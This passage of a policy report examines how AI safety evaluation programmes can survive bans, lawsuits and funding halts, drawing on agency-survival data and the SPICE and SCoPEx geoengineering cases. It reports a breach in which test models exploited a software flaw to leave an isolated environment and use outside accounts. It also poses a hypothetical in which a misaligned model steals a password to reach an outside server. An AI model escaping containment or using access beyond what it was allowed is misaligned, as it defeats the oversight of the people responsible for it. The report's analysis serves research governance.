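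The comparison works less well for ordinary evaluations, which measure abilities that a company has usually given a model in order to sell it. An enhanced virus may never exist if virologists don't make it, but an untested model can still go on sale with the same abilities, so stopping the test may increase the danger.

The July breach weakens this defence but doesn't defeat it. OpenAI's prototype was not going on sale, and the company had removed safeguards that customers would have faced. The accident also came from a mistaken forecast, as did the approval of the EcoHealth experiments. OpenAI thought its test environment was highly isolated, but the models found a flaw in software the company had allowed them to use.

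Recovery is easier with a model than with a virus, because OpenAI could switch its prototype off, while nobody can recall an escaped virus. This advantage would disappear if a model copied itself to outside machines. That possibility is not far-fetched, since in July the models used accounts on other services, including one to store data.

Critics have good reason to demand strict containment for hacking tests with real tools and for research that makes a capable model more dangerous. They have much less reason to object to written questions like DualChem's or to experiments on small models that couldn't do much damage if they escaped. A rule against "testing dangerous capabilities" would restrict all of these equally.

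### Would a ban exempt safety research?

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced that they would introduce a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The announcement cited the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. The sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

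In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, systems that can easily be modified to do so, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary mentions no exemption for safety research. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

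The bill would ban more than superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, reports that the bill lists six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. Nobody, inside or outside a company, could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill's sponsors have said that today's models can do both.

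Read literally, those four verbs would reach a good deal of safety work.

| Safety work on a model with a listed trait | Verb that might cover it |
|---|---|
| An outside evaluator keeps a copy for testing | Possess |
| A charity pays for research on it | Fund |
| A company runs it internally to look for flaws | Deploy |
| Researchers train a model to hack so that they can study it | Develop |

Work on small or old models without the traits would probably be safe, but the law could discourage anyone from looking for the traits in a powerful model. According to Reason, criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A test that finds a forbidden trait is evidence that the model's owner knew about it.

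In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had begun to improve about twice as fast on clearly defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Reason, which cites the estimate, asks whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. If the bill became law, METR's estimate could help decide whether a company's main product was illegal. An evaluator in that position would have richer opponents than the agency that offended back surgeons did.

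The sponsors could answer that any exemption would become a loophole. An AI system that speeds up safety research can usually speed up other AI research too, and a company could call almost anything safety work. They also expect some testing to continue, since their proposed agency would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities, which is hard to do without tests. Still, the summary includes no exemption of either kind, though a supervised one for testing would carry much less risk than a general one for "safety".

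It was unclear in September how much support the bill would get, and it probably has little chance of passing whole. A smaller version is more plausible. Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. Democrats won control of Congress in November, which improves the odds. Even the smaller bill could cover safety researchers who use AI to automate their own experiments, unless its definition distinguished them from everyone else. Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

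### The lawsuit against the developers

On 12 November four non-profits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices. The plaintiffs claim that the unlawful practices include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

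The effect on safety research would depend on the wording of any court order. An order would mainly bind the companies, so outside evaluators could go on studying existing models. The companies' own safety teams would be more exposed, because training a deceptive model to study deception is literally developing a new model. A judge could exempt such work, but only if someone requested it.

The suit could do harm even if it fails. The complaint opens with the July breach, then quotes the companies' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. The plaintiffs are entitled to use these admissions to support their case, but company lawyers may now advise safety researchers to publish less about what went wrong. If they do, outside evaluators will lose information they can't easily replace.

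### Alarm has also helped the testers

Testing has gained many new supporters because of the same fears. Common Dreams reported that on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct NIST to publish voluntary standards for deploying AI agents safely. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND paper that urges the United States to invest in AI safety now because nobody knows how the next few years will go.

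Some proposals combine testing with a ban. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed certain powerful systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. It would give private evaluators much more work, whereas Sanders and Casar's bill might take work away from them.

Not all of this support came from the summer's accidents. U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* had proposed an AI evaluation programme in the Energy Department a year earlier, and the House committee voted to double CAISI's authorised budget a month before the Hugging Face breach. The breach probably made existing ideas more urgent and easier to win support for.

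Support also does not guarantee funding, and voluntary standards may not create any paid work for evaluators. Evaluators may benefit sooner from demand by companies, which need credible outsiders to investigate their accidents. If Congress requires independent tests without funding them, developers will probably choose and pay the testers, which will bring evaluators more money but make them less independent.

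## Which structural choices protect the rest of a portfolio?

An AI evaluator can't rule out an escaped model or a bankrupt donor, but the evaluator and its funders can decide beforehand how much other work would stop if either happened. Governments and research funders have tried most of the available protections, though seldom in a way that lets anyone measure the results. The best data are on how long whole US agencies survive.

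### A basis in statute

Government agencies close more often than their reputation for permanence suggests. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, traced 426 US agencies founded between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had closed by the end of that period. He did not count an agency as closed if it had only changed its name. He gives the share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, which is also the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

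In any given year, agencies that Congress had created by law were about half as likely to close as those the executive branch had created on its own authority. A president can undo an executive order alone, but ending a statutory agency usually takes a vote in Congress, where the committees that wrote the law may defend it. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, estimated that statutory agencies were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely than the others to last 15 years, and 20 to 30 points more likely to last 50 years.

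*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) used finer categories for how agencies were founded, in a sample of 398 agencies, none designed to be temporary. Its estimates imply the following differences from agencies founded by executive order.

| How the agency began | Yearly risk of closure | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Departmental order | 0.7 | 1.4 |
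| Reorganisation plan (took effect unless Congress objected) | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Statute | 0.35 | 3.0 |

Congress may write laws mainly for agencies that already have strong support, and that support would then explain some of the gap. Lewis tried to account for this by controlling for each agency's function and the politics at its founding. The data also leave out research institutions and offices too small for the government's official manual, so they probably would not have included a centre the size of CAISI.

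A statute does not guarantee funding, and the bill to write CAISI into law is only an authorisation. A statute can also lock in an office's weaknesses. The CAISI bill would cap the number of technical experts the office could hire, and the bill's sponsor offered and then withdrew an amendment to remove the cap, Roll Call reported.

Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of closure rises at first and peaks around its fifth year, or as late as its twelfth in some of their models. They think politicians wait to learn how an agency behaves before they go to the trouble of closing it. CAISI turned three in November 2026, so its riskiest years may lie ahead. However, the yearly risk was over 60% higher when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, which will no longer be the case in January. Divided government should make CAISI harder to abolish, but it may also make the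 bill harder to pass.

### Separate budget lines and separate hosts

A project with its own budget line can lose its funding without other projects losing theirs. But the numerical model of scandals and group sizes showed that small groups are easy targets for ordinary budget cuts.

The agency data provide little evidence that separate budget lines offer protection. Lewis found that agencies with their own budget line had a yearly risk of closure about 13% lower than those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But he used the budget line as a rough measure of an agency's size, and he compared whole agencies, so his study is a poor test of separate lines within one research office.

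In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress targeted three science agencies in the Interior Department. The Bureau of Mines lost its staff and most of its functions. The National Biological Service closed as a separate agency, but the US Geological Survey, founded in 1879, survived and took in most of its people and work. A larger, older organisation with many users could shelter work that a newer agency could not protect by itself, although three cases can't establish a rule.

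An isolated body is safe from scandals elsewhere but may have few allies if it causes one itself. A reasonable compromise is separate budget lines inside a large, well-liked host. For CAISI, this would mean staying within NIST, whose measurement standards many industries use, with one line for testing models and another for research on methods. However, the host's managers may give up one line to protect the others, as the CDC did with gun research.

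### The SPICE balloon

A stage gate is a point where a funder releases money for the next, riskier part of a project only if the project meets certain conditions. The rest of the project can continue in the meantime. The best-documented case is Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), a British study of whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. According to The Conversation, three public research councils funded it from 2010 with a grant of £1.6 million.

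Most of the work took place in laboratories and on computers. But the engineers were also considering how to deliver the particles, perhaps through a 20-kilometre pipe hanging from a giant helium balloon. They wanted to test a one-kilometre version outdoors. The test would pump up about 150 litres of water and show how the balloon and pipe moved in the wind.

The water was harmless, but *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (Stilgoe, 2015) recounts that the researchers had called the test the first of a geoengineering technology in the UK. Many campaigners saw it as a step towards actual geoengineering. A group of international organisations told the British climate minister in an open letter that the test would make Britain look unserious about cutting emissions.

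The research councils held back the money for the balloon test alone, according to Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project*. To get it, the team had to meet five criteria, which Fondazione Bassetti (2013) lists in its summary of a paper on the case:

1. The team had identified the risks and could keep them acceptably low.
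2. The test complied with the relevant regulations.
3. The team had explained clearly what the project was and what it was for.
4. The team had described possible uses and effects, and had a way to keep reviewing them.
5. The team had ways to find out what the public and interested groups thought.

An independent panel judged the team's answers and advised postponing the test. The panel's members were an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, someone from civil society and two social scientists, according to slides from the National Academies.

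For the fifth criterion, Pidgeon and colleagues held workshops in which members of the public spent a day and a half learning about and discussing the project. Almost all participants were willing to let the test go ahead, though very few were comfortable with actually using the particles.

The team's next problem was a patent application, which none of the criteria covered. Two of SPICE's engineers and an outside consultant had applied to patent the delivery system before the project began. The funders knew about the application, but the rest of the team did not learn the details until a year into the project.

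In May 2012 the team cancelled the test. The team's leader, Matthew Watson, explained why in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon*. He said that no international rules covered such experiments, that the patent had caused "significant discomfort", and that settling both issues would take so long that postponing the test would amount to cancelling it. Hugh Hunt, one of the engineers on the patent application, put more weight on the funder's failure to give approval, saying, "We've decided we've had enough of waiting."

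Hunt also said that almost all of SPICE was going ahead as normal. His group flew kites to see how wind affected the strings and kept modelling pumps and pipes on computers. John Shepherd, who had chaired an influential Royal Society report on geoengineering, called the balloon "an optional extra" to more important science. In November 2014 SPICE announced its results alongside two other publicly funded geoengineering projects, according to *Geoengineering our climate is not a 'quick fix'* (2014). One of the two had started in 2012, the year of the cancellation.

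The gate probably helped, because the councils could refuse the balloon test without reconsidering the rest of the project. But modelling was much less controversial than an outdoor test, so it might have survived anyway. The gate also had a drawback, since a long delay in a short project can have the same effect as a refusal without anyone having to justify it.

### SCoPEx and the limits of a review panel

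Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) also had an independent panel. But SCoPEx was itself an outdoor experiment, rather than a larger project that included one, as SPICE was, so it had much less other work to continue if the experiment was cancelled. Its researchers planned to release particles from a high-altitude balloon and study the effects.

Harvard set up an advisory committee in 2019, about five years after the researchers conceived the experiment, according to Frumkin and Peng. The first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, was meant only to test the equipment. It was postponed after an Indigenous peoples' group objected, Kahn and Levien (2021) reported in *SEAS Researchers Postpone Test Flight for Controversial Geoengineering Project To Block Sun*. The committee wanted broad public engagement in Sweden before it made a final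 recommendation, and the Keutsch Group, which ran the experiment, agreed to wait.

In late 2023 the team told the advisory committee that it intended to suspend the project (SCoPEx Advisory Committee, 2024), and Harvard announced the project's end in March 2024. The Indigenous Environmental Network (2024), which had opposed the experiment since 2017, welcomed the news.

The two projects differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough. But a gate can only protect work that doesn't depend on the work it holds back. An AI programme could fund interpretability and written tests without conditions, and put the gate before anyone trains a capable model to deceive or hack. The panel should also ask who would profit from the work, a question the SPICE criteria did not include.

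### Narrow stopping rules

Officials often write the rule for a halt in a hurry, after something has gone wrong. A funder that writes it in advance can make it much narrower.

A funding halt can include exceptions, as section 8131 did for four lines of DARPA research. Exceptions protect only work that the drafters have heard of, and Congress made none for the privacy research. An AI programme should therefore keep a short, current list of its projects and what each one does, to give to anyone who has to draft a halt.

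Graded risk classes, such as the NIH's containment levels, protect obscure work better because a project's class doesn't depend on whether a politician knows about it. They require experts to agree roughly on the risks, and they go out of date. For AI, written questions could form the lowest class, tests with software tools a middle one, and training that strengthens a dangerous trait the highest. Someone would have to revise these classes often, because a small model may be able to do next year what only a large one can do now.

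A funder could also penalise only the project at first, and go further only if investigators find that managers knew about the violation or ignored warnings. Under the 2026 policy on high-risk biology, by contrast, a whole university can be punished for one scientist's violation.

A pause should also have a route for appeals and an end date, after which work restarts automatically. Exemptions let the MERS mouse studies resume after about two months, while the tuberculosis grants, which had no such route, have waited for more than a year. An end date means that officials have to justify extending the pause, instead of scientists having to justify ending it. Dangerous work could restart just because a reviewer was slow, so the automatic restart should apply only to the lower risk classes.

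### Several funders

Suppose each donor has a 10% chance of withdrawing in any year. A programme with one donor has a 10% chance of losing all its funding. With two equal donors who decide independently, it has a 1% chance of losing all its funding and an 18% chance of losing half. The average loss is the same, but a programme that loses half its funding can usually keep its core staff while it looks for more.

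The evidence from real disputes is thin, but it also suggests that having several funders helps. The Global Disinformation Index and recombinant DNA research both had several, and both survived.

More funders mean more reports to write and more people who can object to a project. They also protect a portfolio much less if the same event could hurt them all, as a fall in AI share prices could hurt three AI companies.

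### Independence from politicians and companies

Congress can shield an agency from the president in several ways. Lewis estimated that nearly 60% of agencies exempt from the White House's normal budget review would last 50 years, compared with 20% of other agencies. About 35% of agencies whose leaders served fixed terms would last that long, compared with about 25% of those without fixed terms. Agencies whose appointees could not all come from one party were more than twice as likely as others to last 50 years.

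A fixed term might have helped CAISI, which lost two directors in four months. But the figures cover agencies founded before 1998, and the Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

These protections are also meant to guard against presidents. Lewis argues that insulated agencies last longer because their policies stay close to what Congress wants, but this doesn't help an agency when Congress is angry with it. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, was outside normal White House budget review, but Congress closed it in 1995.

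An evaluator that is free to publish is more useful, but its budget may be no safer. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics was part of the US Agriculture Department. Its forecasts of cotton prices angered some members of Congress, and its survey of a Mississippi community angered Southern conservatives. The Eisenhower administration abolished the bureau and moved its functions to two other agencies. An AI testing body that reports bad news about a popular product runs a similar risk.

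Outsiders have little reason to defend an evaluator whose findings they never see, so there is a case for publishing them. Evaluators should agree on publication terms with a developer before testing starts. For example, the contract could give the developer 60 days to fix a flaw and let it remove details that would help an attacker, but not let it block the report. The main drawback is that some developers may refuse access on those terms.

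### Giving up, moving or renaming the contested work

Giving up the contested work may deter a second attack, as it seems to have done for the CDC's injury centre, but the work may not get done. Moving it to another organisation can preserve it but also hide it, as happened with some of TIA's tools. If an AI programme moves risky experiments to a laboratory with better containment, it should publish where they went and who oversees them.

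Renaming is cheaper, and its record is mixed:

- **Total Information Awareness:** the new name failed, because Congress banned the programme under both.
- **The Global Engagement Center:** its successor office closed about four months after the centre did.
- **The health care research agency AHCPR:** it survived under a new name, but it had already given up its guidelines, which probably mattered more.
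- **CAISI:** the testing continued under each of its names, but the administrations that chose the later names also wanted the testing, so the names may not have made much difference.
- **NIH grants:** removing flagged words probably helped some scientists get past a keyword search.

Renaming a project can get it past software, or past people who know only its name, but seldom past opponents who already follow it closely. It can also look like concealment. An AI programme would do better to choose a specific and accurate name from the start, such as "chemical-risk testing", so that a dispute over the broad term "AI safety" is less likely to affect it.

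### Would an AI evaluation clearinghouse be well protected?

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a federal clearinghouse for AI audits. It would accredit auditing firms that met minimum standards, collect fees from developers that chose to take part, and assign an auditor to each audit, so developers would no longer pick their own. The Federation cited the auditing of company accounts as one model. Accountants do that work under an independent board that the government oversees.

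| Protective choice | Evidence that it protects other work | How the clearinghouse compares |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | Good, but only for whole agencies | Strong if Congress passes a law |
| Separate lines and hosts | Mixed | Separate auditors, but one shared clearinghouse |
| Stage gate | One well-documented case | Accreditation screens firms, not risky tests |
| Narrow stopping rules | Fairly good | Could suspend one auditor and keep the others |
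| Several funders | Thin | Many payers, but all in one industry |
| Independence | Good against presidents, weak against Congress | Developers can't choose the auditor, but can leave |

The plan's main strength is that it separates paying an auditor from choosing one. An auditor that reported a serious flaw would not have to worry about the developer hiring a more forgiving one next time. If an auditor behaved badly, the clearinghouse could withdraw that auditor's accreditation and give its work to another firm.

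The voluntary fees are the weakest part. If five developers paid equal shares, one that disliked its audit could remove a fifth of the income by leaving. Developers could commit to pay for several years at a time, or government buyers could insist on accredited audits, which would make leaving expensive.

The clearinghouse would also be a new single point of failure. A scandal there could stop every audit, including those by firms that had done nothing wrong. Accreditations should therefore remain valid for a fixed period even if the clearinghouse closes.

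In the agency data, regulatory agencies had about a 48% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 25% for others, so a body that oversees auditors might last longer than one that only advises. Agencies run by a board tended to last about half as long as those with a single head. But Lewis's estimates imply that a board-run agency would last about two and a half times as long as an ordinary agency if its members served fixed terms and could not all come from one party.

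### Redesigning one AI safety programme

Suppose a university centre has a single $6 million annual grant for AI safety. It spends $2.5 million on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and another $2.5 million on misuse testing, which checks whether models would help someone carry out an attack. The last $1 million pays for deliberately misaligned models, which researchers have trained to deceive.

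One day a misaligned model uses a staff member's password to reach a server outside the university. The funder suspends the whole grant because it isn't divided into parts that can be suspended separately. The centre could have prepared by separating what the three kinds of work share.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| One grant from one funder | Three awards from at least two funders |
| One computer cluster and one set of passwords | Misaligned models on their own machines, with no internet connection |
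| One access agreement with AI companies | A separate agreement for misuse testing |
| One director in charge of everything | A lead for each award, and a safety officer who reports to the funders |
| One name, "AI safety" | Three names that describe the work |

One dependency between projects is scientific and harder to remove. The interpretability team needs deceptive models to test whether its methods work. It could keep copies of small deceptive models that are too weak to do much damage and that a reviewer has cleared in advance, but its experiments on more capable ones would still have to stop after an incident.

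The award for work on misaligned models would at first pay only for small models. An independent panel would have to approve the containment, the purpose, the public explanation and any financial interests before the team trained a capable model.

All three awards would include the same stopping rule. If a misaligned model escaped, the award funding that work would stop on the first day, along with any other work that used the same machines, passwords or model. The safety officer would have five working days to check everything else against a register of each project's staff, models and equipment. Hacking tests would pause until that check was finished, while written misuse tests and most interpretability work continued. Any project could appeal, and after 30 days the halt would lapse for low-risk work unless the panel renewed it and gave reasons. Work on the misaligned models would restart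 only with the panel's approval.

The funders would hold copies of the register, so the centre could not move the contested work under another heading without their knowledge. This answers part of the accountability objection. If investigators found that the centre's managers had ignored warnings about all three awards, all three should stop.

Suppose the redesign raises administration from 10% of the budget to 13%, which adds $180,000 a year. Suppose also that the chance of a serious incident is 10% a year, and that an incident would have a 60% chance of stopping the other $5 million of work for a year without the separation and a 20% chance with it. The redesign would then cut the expected yearly loss from $300,000 to $100,000, for a net saving of only $20,000 a year. If the chance of an incident were below 9%, the redesign would cost more than it saved.

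This calculation leaves out the researchers who would quit during a long halt, whose loss would strengthen the case for the redesign, and the price of the extra machines, which would weaken it. The stopping rule and the register would cost far less than three separate awards and might prevent much of the same damage, so a small centre should probably start with them.
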